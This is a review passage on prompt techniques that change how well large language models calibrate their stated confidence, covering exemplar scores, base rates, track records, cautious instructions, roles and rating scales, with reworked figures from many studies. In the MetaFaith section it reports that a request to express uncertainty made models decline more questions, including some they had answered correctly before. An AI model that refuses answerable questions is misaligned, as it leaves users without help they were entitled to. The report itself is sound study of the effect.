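In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, changing only the exemplars' confidence scores and keeping their questions and answers fixed. They tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on three tasks. In one task, the model has to find the humorous edit of a film or artist's name. One exemplar changes "the guns of navarone" to "the gins of navarone" and gives a confidence of 5 out of 10.

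The base models saw two exemplars, and the researchers tried different pairs of scores. The instruction-tuned models saw a single score, which ranged from 1 to 10. The researchers recorded how accurate the answers were and how closely stated confidence followed the answer's token probability.

When two exemplars had the same score, the model's scores varied less, which weakened their correlation with token probability, as copying would. A very high score in an exemplar often pushed the model's scores to between 8 and 10, also with less variety. Exemplar scores that were close but different worked best. The researchers settled on 5 and 6 for one prompt, 4 and 5 for another, and a single 2 for the instruction-tuned models. The advantage of close scores can't be fully separated from the harm of high ones, because two scores can't be far apart on this scale unless one is fairly high.

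These are signs of anchoring, but the models didn't just copy the exemplar scores. In a later test of three models with the standard prompts, whose exemplar scores were all between 2 and 6, mean stated confidence was still 8.4. Either low scores have a weak effect, or the models' tendency to give high scores overcomes most of it. Low exemplar scores would then be an unreliable way to reduce overconfidence, while high ones could easily increase it.

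The same researchers also used random scores in a test where models wrote free-form answers, so one correct answer in the prompt could have a confidence of 0 and the next a 10. On TriviaQA, with ten such exemplars, the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence still correlated with the consistency of their sampled answers, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.59. The models evidently had some sense of their own uncertainty that didn't come from the exemplars. The test had no version with sensible scores, so we don't know how much the random ones hurt.

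None of this measures calibration directly. A model's stated confidence can follow its token probabilities closely and still be far too high, and token probabilities are often miscalibrated too. Zhang and colleagues also found that more varied confidence scores correlated better with token probabilities but were further from them on average. Exemplars that restore variety could therefore improve the ranking of answers while making the numbers less accurate.

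### Exemplars also change the answers

The questions and answers in exemplars affect calibration even without confidence scores. In an earlier paper, *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, a different group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), measured this effect using token probabilities from first-generation Llama models. They drew new exemplars for each test question and averaged the results over ten runs. For reasoning questions, the exemplars also included written explanations. The table gives some of their results for the 30-billion-parameter model.

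| Question set | ECE with 0, 1 and 8 exemplars | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 0.261, 0.043, 0.047 | 37%, 83%, 86% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.083, 0.163, 0.080 | 61%, 93%, 96% |
| OpenBookQA (science reasoning) | 0.036, 0.231, 0.191 | 39%, 56%, 66% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.048, 0.232, 0.289 | 36%, 59%, 65% |

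Adding one exemplar raised accuracy on all eight question sets the researchers tabulated, but it also raised ECE on six. They describe calibration as worsening with the first few exemplars and then improving. That fits the film reviews, but on CommonsenseQA calibration was worse with eight exemplars than with one. Of the seven sets tested with eight exemplars, four still had a higher ECE than with none.

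A higher ECE here can reflect underconfidence rather than overconfidence. With one exemplar, the model judged 93% of the film reviews correctly. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.07 to the ECE of 0.163, and more than half of the error must have come from underconfidence. The exemplar had improved the model's accuracy more than its confidence.

Variety mattered in these experiments too, and lengthening the prompt wasn't enough to improve calibration. On the film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.098 with one exemplar to 0.064 with eight different ones. Repeating a single exemplar to fill the prompt raised ECE to 0.111 or 0.219, depending on how it was repeated. In the worse case, accuracy also fell from 74% to 61%.

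Expressions of confidence in the prompt can also change the answers. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" after trivia questions and let the model complete the answer. Over four question sets, GPT-3 was right 40% of the time after phrases that expressed certainty and 47% of the time after phrases that expressed doubt. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 63% with no added phrase.

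Verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "realize", caused most of the drop in accuracy. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital city only 14% of the time, while many other phrases gave perfect accuracy. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto suspect that the model was imitating its training data. They found that on question-and-answer websites, expressions of certainty tend to appear in questions and expressions of uncertainty in answers.

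The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which was right 79% of the time after the more emphatic phrases and 82% after hedges. It may not occur at all when today's models report their confidence. Still, it is a reason to check accuracy when testing exemplars with high scores, especially since Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiment also found that the scores shown in exemplars affected how well the models did the task. An exemplar with a score of 95% could raise stated confidence and make the answers worse, and both would add to overconfidence.

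### Which exemplars are likely to help

The best-supported warning is against using examples that show a single confidence score or only high ones. Models can copy these scores or drift toward them, and when scores vary less, it is harder to tell strong answers from weak ones. But the evidence comes from small models and from correlations with token probability. It is still unclear whether the same examples worsen ECE in a leading commercial model.

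The advice to use exemplars with large models and avoid them with small ones is less well supported. It comes mainly from the 2024 study, where the filter had removed exact copies and the small group contained only three models. The 2026 trivia results partly agree with it, since the two smaller models lost more than gpt-oss-20B did. But gpt-oss-20B, the largest of the three, gained nothing on trivia, and all three gained a little on math. A model's initial miscalibration probably matters as much as its size. Exemplars with middling confidence scores might help a very overconfident model and hurt one like Claude Opus 4.6, which was already underconfident on ConfidenceBench.

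Good exemplars are also hard to write. People usually put correct answers in them, and if every answer is correct, the only calibrated score is 100%. A calibrated set of exemplars with 60% confidence scores would need four wrong answers in every ten. Three exemplars are too few to show this, and a longer set with many wrong answers might teach the model to answer incorrectly. Yang, Tsai and Yamada included wrong answers but didn't vary how many. None of these studies isolated the effect of exemplar order, which could matter if models give more weight to the last score they see.

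## What happens when the prompt gives a base rate or a track record?

A user who distrusts a model's confidence can put facts in the prompt instead of sample scores. The user can state a base rate, for example that about 20% of bills like this one become law, or have the model look for one before it considers the details of the case. The user can also include a track record, which is information about the model rather than the event.

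A base rate given in the prompt is at least a real figure, though it may come from the wrong group. A base rate that the model recalls may have the same problem and may also be false. A track record may come from questions very different from the one the model has to answer next.

### A Bayesian update with numbers

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence about the case at hand. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of bill passes, and the finance minister endorses 60% of the bills that pass and 15% of those that fail. Out of 100 bills, 20 pass, and 12 of these are endorsed. Of the 80 that fail, 12 are also endorsed. Half of the 24 endorsed bills therefore pass, so a forecaster who learns of the endorsement should raise the probability from 20% to 50%.

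The calculation is easier to extend in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The base rate gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25. The endorsement multiplies them by 60/15, or 4, for odds of 1, or a 50% chance. The table shows what happens when the forecaster gets part of the calculation wrong. The true chance is 50% throughout.

| Calculation | Starting point | Odds multiplied by | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
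|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 4 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Ignores the base rate | 50% | 4 | 80% | 0.340 |
| Uses bills that reached a final vote | 60% | 4 | 86% | 0.378 |
| Uses every bill ever introduced | 5% | 4 | 17% | 0.356 |
| Counts the endorsement twice | 20% | 4 × 4 | 80% | 0.340 |

All four mistakes produce overconfidence. The 17% forecast is overconfident even though it looks cautious, because it gives failure an 83% chance when half of such bills pass. A model can also double count evidence that the base rate already reflects. If the prompt gives the 50% pass rate for endorsed bills and the model then adjusts for the endorsement, it arrives at 80%.

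Ignoring the base rate is a well-known human error, and *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 made it about as often as people do. Newer models can do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt, but that reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improve their performance.

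### Evidence from a shared source

Double counting is hard to avoid when several reports come from one source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents using the same model and the same documents may supply much less independent evidence than their three messages appear to. An obvious prompt fix is to tell the model reading the reports to count each source once.

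Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using artificial problems with exact answers. Each prompt stated a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75% and showed six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also specified how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, from independent errors to exact copies.

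Suppose the base rate is 50% and all six reports agree. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. If the reports from each source are copies of one another, there are two independent pieces of evidence and the correct answer is 78%. If all six reports are independent, it is 98%. A model that treats copies as independent is overconfident by 20 points, and one that makes the opposite mistake is underconfident by the same amount.

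Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. Following it worsened their expected Brier score by 0.044 when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave copies nearly as much weight as independent reports, so the instruction improved its score by 0.030 for copies but worsened it by 0.030 for independent reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the stated base rate, giving the reports less than a third of their proper weight on the log-odds scale. The instruction improved Luna's score by 0.014 on independent reports, although Luna followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 cases.

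The two accurate models used some reasoning and the other two didn't, which fits Filbry's result, but the accurate models were also more capable. All the prompts contained the base rate, so the experiment can't show how much stating it helped.

### Thirty-eight forecasting prompts

Real forecasting questions don't come with exact probabilities for the evidence. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, weather and other subjects. The questions resolved in December 2024, after all the models' training data ended. The first study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, which had no search tools and were given only the question.

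The control prompt only asked for a forecast between 0% and 100%. The other 37 prompts changed its wording. "Base Rate First" had the model work out how often similar events had happened and adjust that figure for the case at hand. "Bayesian Reasoning" had it start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information, writing down each new estimate. Neither prompt supplied a base rate or any new information.

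The researchers compared each forecast with the control forecast from the same model on the same question. The changes in Brier score below come from their main analysis, which accounted for differences among questions and models. A negative change means the forecasts improved.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Mean distance from 50% (control: 0.134) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning ("out of 100 similar cases...") | −0.014 | 0.152 |
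| Base Rate First | −0.011 | 0.159 |
| Chain of Thought | −0.011 | 0.172 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | 0.139 |
| Warning against overconfidence | 0.000 | 0.137 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | 0.199 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select (five candidate answers) | +0.033 | 0.175 |

Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The improvement from Base Rate First had a corrected p-value of 0.774 in the paper. That figure seems to include the correction twice, since the reported test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after it. Neither corrected value is significant. A simpler analysis that treated all forecasts as independent found significant gains for Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning, but it probably overstates the certainty because four models answering the same question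 tend to make similar mistakes.

The second study used the same questions, added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and combined the more promising prompts. Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning changed the Brier score by 0.000, and Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning changed it by −0.004. So the small gain from asking for base rates nearly disappeared. Schoenegger and colleagues say the effects on the reasoning models were largely the same as on the other models.

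The second study didn't retest Bayesian Reasoning, but it included a similar prompt written by experienced human forecasters. With this prompt, the model estimated the odds of the event, re-estimated them assuming that each of two or three related statements was true, and then gave an overall judgment. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023. Its forecasts averaged 50%, while the averages for the six models were between about 41% and 45%. It may therefore have worsened the score by raising forecasts in general, perhaps because the model had just assumed that several related statements were true.

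### Were the Bayesian forecasts overconfident?

The paper reports no calibration curve or ECE, so it directly shows only that the Bayesian prompt made forecasts more extreme and less accurate. Extreme forecasts aren't overconfident if they are right often enough. However, the reported averages allow an indirect check for overconfidence.

Write each forecast as 50% plus a distance d, which is negative for forecasts below 50%. Let s be +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Then

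Brier score = 0.25 + mean of d² − mean of d × s

The mean of d² is the penalty for moving away from 50%, and the last term is the reward for moving in the right direction. If forecasts are calibrated, the reward is twice the penalty, because s then averages 2d across events forecast at 50% plus d.

The paper's means and standard deviations determine the penalty for each prompt, which is 0.036 for the control. The change in reward follows from the change in Brier score.

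| Prompt | Change in cost | Change in reward | Change in reward needed to justify the extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Rate First | +0.012 | +0.023 | +0.023 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.027 | −0.003 | +0.053 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.015 | −0.018 | +0.029 |

The Bayesian Reasoning prompt pushed forecasts much further from 50% without making them point more strongly toward what happened, which is strong indirect evidence of greater overconfidence. Base Rate First also made forecasts more extreme, but they improved by about enough to justify it. These estimates are rough because there were 100 questions and a few forecasts are missing, and the gain from Base Rate First may be due to chance. The gain could also come partly from lower forecasts in general, which averaged 42.8% with this prompt and 45.3% with the control. Lower forecasts would help on any set of questions where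 most events don't happen.

Calibration plots would settle the matter, and other forecasting studies include them. The plots in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) show that Qwen-32B gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened about half the time.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning properly about probabilities. Double counting is a plausible explanation. When the prompt contains no new information, a model has to come up with its own considerations, and several of them may be versions of one idea. If it starts at 50% and finds three considerations that each multiply the odds by 1.5, it ends at 77%. If all three restate the same fact, it should have stopped at 60%.

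Some newer agents also grow more confident without becoming more accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two forecasting agents, trained with different reinforcement learning methods, as they revised their estimates during research. On 229 questions, one agent's mean confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. The other agent's score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 on the same questions, so repeated updating doesn't always cause the problem.

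### When the prompt supplies the base rate

A stated base rate can help only if it adds information the model doesn't already have. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 that search for information and revise a probability as they find it. For questions about data series, such as whether a share price will rise, the prompt included the historical base rate for that source and type of question. Including the base rate made a negligible difference, because the agent found better data by searching. On these questions, the base rates alone had a Brier score of about 0.174, and the full system using Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.139.

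When people were betting on a question, the prompt included the market price instead, which improved the forecasts substantially. A market price reflects what many people know about one event, whereas a base rate treats all events in a group alike. Murphy also tried a Bayesian calculation, in which the model estimated how likely the evidence was under each outcome and a formula then updated the forecast. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its forecast directly.

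Base rates probably help most when a model makes extreme forecasts and is often wrong. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Forecasting the base rate for every trial scored 0.193, where lower is better. The Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini forecasts scored between 0.101 and 0.130, but a DeepSeek model that answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials scored 0.223.

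About 75% of the trials were completed. If the DeepSeek model had moved a 0% forecast a quarter of the way toward that figure, its penalty for a completed trial would have dropped from 1 to 0.66. The same move would have added only 0.004 to the penalty for a correct forecast of 100%. The other models' forecasts already distinguished well between completed and uncompleted trials, so moving them far toward the base rate could have removed useful information.

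Even good models can have only a small advantage over a base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found that on prediction-market questions that resolved after training, four Claude models beat a base-rate forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033, and Qwen 32B didn't significantly beat it. These comparisons show how good a base rate is by itself, but they don't test what happens when a prompt includes it.

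### A scored game as a track record

The quiz record in Fang and colleagues' method, REHEARSE, comes from a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The model picks one of four answers and states its confidence, which determines how many points it can win or lose. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187.

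The researchers then included a record of the whole game in the prompt for each new question. For every round, the record listed the model's answer and confidence, the correct answer and the score. It also included running totals for accuracy and mean confidence, with a comment such as "You are currently overconfident." They instructed the model to study this feedback and adjust its confidence.

The table shows the effect of the record without the step-by-step instruction, averaged over academic questions (MMLU-Pro), trivia (TriviaQA) and grade-school math (GSM8K).

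| Model | ECE without and with the record | Brier score without and with | AUROC without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534, 0.474 | 0.529, 0.457 | 0.565, 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452, 0.412 | 0.451, 0.411 | 0.558, 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159, 0.149 | 0.181, 0.174 | 0.721, 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101, 0.080 | 0.112, 0.109 | 0.720, 0.684 |

ECE fell for all four models, while accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly, so better answers don't explain the drop. Discrimination improved in the two models that started with almost none and declined in the two that started with more. The track record may have led the latter two to lower their confidence in correct answers, although these averages can't show which answers were affected.

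A track record can also come from the wrong group of questions. In a sample record from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's confidence was 83% and its accuracy 65%, so it was overconfident by 18 points. That gap was a poor guide to the math problems, where the model was far more overconfident and, as noted earlier, the record alone helped little.

The track record instead worsened calibration for gpt-oss-20B, which was already nearly calibrated on math, with 93.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.011. Its ECE rose to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly to 94.2%. The record most likely made the model underconfident, because an ECE that high from overconfidence would have required an average confidence of about 99%. The Brier score still improved from 0.059 to 0.057, possibly because accuracy rose. AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.594.

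A longer record didn't reliably help either. Fang and colleagues varied its length for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, with the step-by-step instruction included. Llama's ECE on the academic questions was 0.324 with 10 rounds, 0.329 with 50 and 0.382 with 100. They suggest that a long record can crowd the prompt and weaken its message, though the results varied enough between runs that chance could explain much of the difference. Gemma did benefit on math, where its ECE fell from 0.055 with 10 rounds to 0.014 with 50 or 100.

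Ten rounds gave good results even though ten answers give a poor estimate of accuracy. For a model that is right 65% of the time, the standard error is 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for fifty answers. If a ten-round record often works as well as a longer one, the models are probably responding more to the general message that they are overconfident than to the exact figures.

### A scoring rule that rewards extremes

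In their main game, Fang and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper like the Brier score, so honest reports score best on average. They compared it with a "symmetric linear" rule, which they mistakenly call strictly proper.

Under the linear rule, a right answer at confidence c earns c − 0.25, and a wrong one loses the same amount. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

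q(c − 0.25) − (1 − q)(c − 0.25) = (2q − 1)(c − 0.25)

The expected score is a straight line in c. If q is above 50%, the score rises with c, so the best report is the maximum, 99%. If q is below 50%, the best report is the minimum, 25%. If q is exactly 50%, every report has the same expected score.

Suppose the player has a 60% chance of being right. With linear scoring, an honest report of 60% averages 0.07 and a report of 99% averages 0.148. With logarithmic scoring, the honest report gains about 12 points on average and the 99% report loses 39.

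In tests of the full method, the linear rule gave an average ECE only 0.011 higher than the logarithmic rule. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that any proper rule will work, but the linear rule is improper, so the comparison can't support that. The incentives may have had little effect on the models in either game. Both records contained the same kind of comments about overconfidence, and those may have mattered more than the points.

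One of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts also rewarded extreme reports. It promised a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, with $2 less for every point closer to 50%. The forecasts' mean distance from 50% rose from 0.134 to 0.160, and the Brier score worsened by 0.006, which wasn't significant. Users who add a score or reward to a prompt should at least check that honest answers get the best expected result.

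### Learning from successes and failures

A model can also build a track record as it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming jobs in a row. For each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and all earlier jobs and results stayed in the conversation. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could solve half of them.

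GPT-4.1's average estimate barely changed over the nine jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and learned to accept only about half the jobs, which raised its profits. Every model tested, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still gave an average estimate above 50% at the end. Discrimination improved slightly in most models but fell in several smaller ones.

Some remaining overconfidence is reasonable after so few results. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as a record of eight successes in ten jobs. After four more successes and four failures, its new estimate should be 12/18, or 67%. Models also saw results only for the jobs they accepted. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the record, because the instructions also described past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Extended reasoning was turned off so that models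 couldn't solve a job before estimating their chances.

Feedback can lower a model's confidence without making that confidence a better indicator of which answers are right. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six open-weight models had to remember whether they had seen an item earlier or only imagined it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Feedback reduced the odds of a higher rating by 14%. But after a delay, confidence no longer depended on whether an answer was right, and with feedback its relationship to accuracy reversed.

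### Telling a model how accurate it is

The simplest track record would be one sentence, such as "You get 70% of questions like these right." There is little direct evidence on prompts like this, or on prompts that state a base rate. Fang and colleagues' records contained accuracy figures, but also scores, correct answers and verdicts. Barkan and colleagues gave models individual results. Neither experiment compared a true accuracy figure with false ones while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

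That comparison matters because a model could misuse even a true figure. It might write 70% for every answer, which would give a good ECE but no discrimination. Or it might treat the figure as additional evidence, so that if it was already 80% sure of an answer, it would multiply odds of 4 by odds of 2.33 and report 90%, although its accuracy on earlier questions is not new evidence for this answer. A false figure of 90% could raise confidence more simply, if the model moved toward it as small models move toward the scores in exemplars.

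## What do instructions to be cautious or calibrated do?

A user can also give the model only an instruction about confidence, without facts or figures. The instruction might ask for caution, assign a role, define the score or provide a scale. These are the easiest prompt fixes to write, but a mild one may do nothing. In Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison of 38 prompts, a warning against overconfidence left the Brier score unchanged.

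### From very cautious to very confident

Zhou and colleagues' method, SteerConf, uses five prompts graded from very cautious to very confident. The plain prompt, in the middle, asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, which should indicate how likely the answer is to be true. The cautious prompt adds that the model is making important decisions and should avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence. The very cautious prompt also tells it to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The confident prompt tells the model to avoid giving right answers with low confidence, and the very confident prompt also asks for high confidence on almost all answers.

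Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each prompt separately in *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering*, an early version of the same paper. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven question sets, without step-by-step reasoning. The averages below come from their results for each set.

| Prompt | Change in mean confidence (points) | ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | 0.247 | +0.062 |
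| Cautious | −0.8 | 0.408 | +0.020 |
| Plain | – | 0.418 | – |
| Confident | −1.1 | 0.410 | +0.003 |
| Very confident | +1.9 | 0.441 | +0.006 |

Only the very cautious prompt had a large effect. It improved ECE on every set, with results ranging from 0.087 on business ethics to 0.399 on grade-school math. The very confident prompt worsened ECE on six of the seven sets but raised confidence very little, probably because most scores were already close to 100. The confident prompt slightly lowered confidence on all seven sets, the opposite of its intended effect.

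These results help explain why Xiong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such prompts barely change a model's confidence. According to Zhou and colleagues, that study tried only mild instructions, and the mild instructions here also did almost nothing.

But the two prompts differ in more than strength. The mild prompt sets a goal, avoiding confident mistakes, and the model has to work out which answers need lower scores, whereas the strong prompt specifies which numbers to write. Low scores after an instruction to give low scores are evidence that the model follows instructions, and they would appear even if it could not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

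The very cautious prompt improved ECE on every set, but it may have overshot on some answers. On sports questions, mean confidence fell by 14.7 points. If accuracy had stayed the same and every group of answers had remained overconfident, ECE would have fallen from 0.253 to about 0.106. It fell only to 0.160, so either the model got fewer questions right or it became underconfident on some answers. Zhou and colleagues tabulate accuracy only for their combined method, so both explanations remain possible.

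### Combining the five answers

SteerConf's full method combines the results of the five prompts in one formula:

combined confidence = m × a × 1/(1 + s/m)

Here m is the mean of the five stated confidences, s is their standard deviation, and a is the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. Suppose the five prompts, ordered from very cautious to very confident, produce confidences of 60%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 95%, and four of the five answers agree. Then m is 84%, s is 12.4 points and a is 0.8. The last factor is 0.87, and the combined confidence is 59%.

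The method then picks the answer whose confidence is closest to the combined figure. In this example, that is the answer from the very cautious prompt, at 60%. If that answer disagrees with the other four, SteerConf returns the minority answer. This may be why the method made GPT-3.5 less accurate.

For GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning, the full method lowered average ECE from 0.418 to 0.207 and raised AUROC from 0.536 to 0.682. The very cautious prompt alone accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in ECE but less than half of the gain in AUROC. Most of the AUROC gain probably comes from comparing several answers to the same question, which a user could also do by asking the plain prompt five times.

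GPT-4's reversal on business ethics also occurred without step-by-step reasoning. Its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.099, and Llama 3's rose from 0.150 to 0.265. GPT-4's AUROC on that set fell from 0.841 to 0.776, so the method also made its confidence less informative.

### Experts, laypeople and other roles

Giving the model a role is a less direct way to ask for boldness or modesty. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) to play an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. The models received multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ten at a time. They answered the questions in one prompt, and in a separate one they only estimated how many of the ten they could get right.

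All three models gave higher estimates as experts than as laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues measured a role's effect by subtracting the model's usual overconfidence gap from its gap in that role. Suppose a model normally estimates its accuracy at 60% and gets 55% right, but as an expert it estimates 90% and still gets 55%. The gaps are 5 and 35 points, so the role has added 30 points of overconfidence.

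Roles defined by gender and age also shifted the estimates of Llama 3 and Claude 3 without changing their accuracy much. Both models gave lower estimates when playing a woman than when playing a man or a nonbinary person, and lower estimates when playing someone aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing someone in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The paper's introduction describes the Asian role as more confident than the other racial roles, but its conclusion lists it among the underconfident ones.

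A low estimate in the layperson role may be a reasonable guess about such a person, since most laypeople would fail a graduate-level physics test. But it is too low for the model, whose answers still draw on everything it knows. A user who tells a model to answer as a beginner may get the model's usual answers with a beginner's confidence. The effect could be smaller when the model gives its answer and its confidence together, because it then has an answer to judge.

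Asking for the estimate separately is also a prompt fix, and it had mixed results even without a role. GPT-4o's ECE on graduate-level chemistry was 0.485 when it answered and gave its confidence in one reply, and 0.161 when it only estimated its score. But the same change raised Llama 3's ECE on college biology from 0.014 to 0.171. Llama 3 was right 90% of the time there, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.10 to its ECE, and the model must have become underconfident on some questions. The figures are only roughly comparable because one method scores single answers and the other scores groups of ten.

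### Instructions to hedge

Many chatbot answers contain no confidence score, so users have to go by words such as "possibly". In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can make this wording match how sure the model is. For each statement in an answer, they sampled twenty more answers to the same question and measured consistency as the share that didn't contradict the statement. Another model rated how decisive the statement sounded, from 0 to 1. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and consistency, weighted so that all levels of consistency count equally.

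A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure. Without instructions about uncertainty, most models scored about 0.5 or lower, because they sounded almost fully certain even when their answers varied a lot. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped somewhat. With the best of these prompts for each question set, GPT-5's average rose from 0.46 to 0.64 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.61. No single wording was best for every model. Adding a persona to a basic request raised five models' scores by 0 to 0.05.

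Liu and colleagues' own method uses standing instructions, written by a language model, that describe the answering model as highly aware of its own certainty and give examples of hedging phrases. These instructions raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a basic request. Versions without the self-awareness description brought no consistent gains. Human judges preferred answers produced with the full instructions to those from a basic request 83% of the time.

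Uniform hedging could produce much of this improvement. If a model gave every statement a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap between decisiveness and consistency would be 0.25 and the model would score 0.75, even though it hedged doubtful and safe statements equally. A correlation between decisiveness and consistency would be better evidence that a model hedges more on doubtful statements.

Consistency is also sometimes a poor substitute for accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer twenty times gets a perfect score for stating it without hedging. MetaFaith's prompts may therefore make wording more faithful without reducing overconfidence, where a model claims to be right more often than it is.

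The basic request also led models to decline more questions, about 7% compared with 1% without it. The declined questions included some the models had previously answered correctly. With MetaFaith's prompts, models declined only about 2%. A researcher who measured calibration only on answered questions would miss this drawback.

### Scales and round numbers

Nearly every request for a confidence score specifies a scale, usually from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested how much the scale matters with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered academic questions, grade-school math problems and questions about common misconceptions.

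On the usual 0–100 scale, no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

A scale from 0 to 20 lowered ECE for all six models, with little change in accuracy. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.15 to 0.11. However, much of this gain may come from how ECE groups the answers. The table shows the results on the academic questions when Dai and Wang put equal numbers of answers in each group instead of dividing the scale into equal intervals.

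| Model and grouping | ECE on 0–100 | ECE on 0–20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, equal intervals | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2, equal numbers of answers | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, equal intervals | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, equal numbers of answers | 0.078 | 0.075 |

With equal numbers in each group, the advantage of the shorter scale almost disappears. Dai and Wang also found that the shorter scale improved "metacognitive efficiency", from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. This ratio is meant to compare how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. But Dai and Wang derive both parts of the ratio from stated confidence, so the ratio is hard to interpret. Comparing AUROC or Brier scores on the two scales would be more convincing.

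The accuracies are also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 got 78% of the math problems right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, while the much smaller models that Yang, Wu and colleagues tested got at least 93% right on problems from the same collection. Grading errors could explain this, though they would probably affect all the scales about equally.

In two open-weight models, multiples of five had between 92% and 94% of the token probability on the 0–100 scale and still had between 67% and 70% on the 0–20 scale, where they represent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that switched from its usual 90 out of 100 to 15 out of 20 would seem 15 percentage points less confident, but it might only have switched to another round number.

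Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 or 60, and told the models that this lowest number meant no confidence at all. A minimum of 20 made no significant difference. With a minimum of 60, the models' reports stayed near the top of the scale, when they should have spread over the remaining 40 points. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered little more than one point. Unusual ranges also caused errors. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of reports, depending on the model, fell clearly outside the range.

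To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each report to a value between 0 and 1:

rescaled confidence = (report − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

This conversion can change measured calibration even if the model writes exactly the same numbers.

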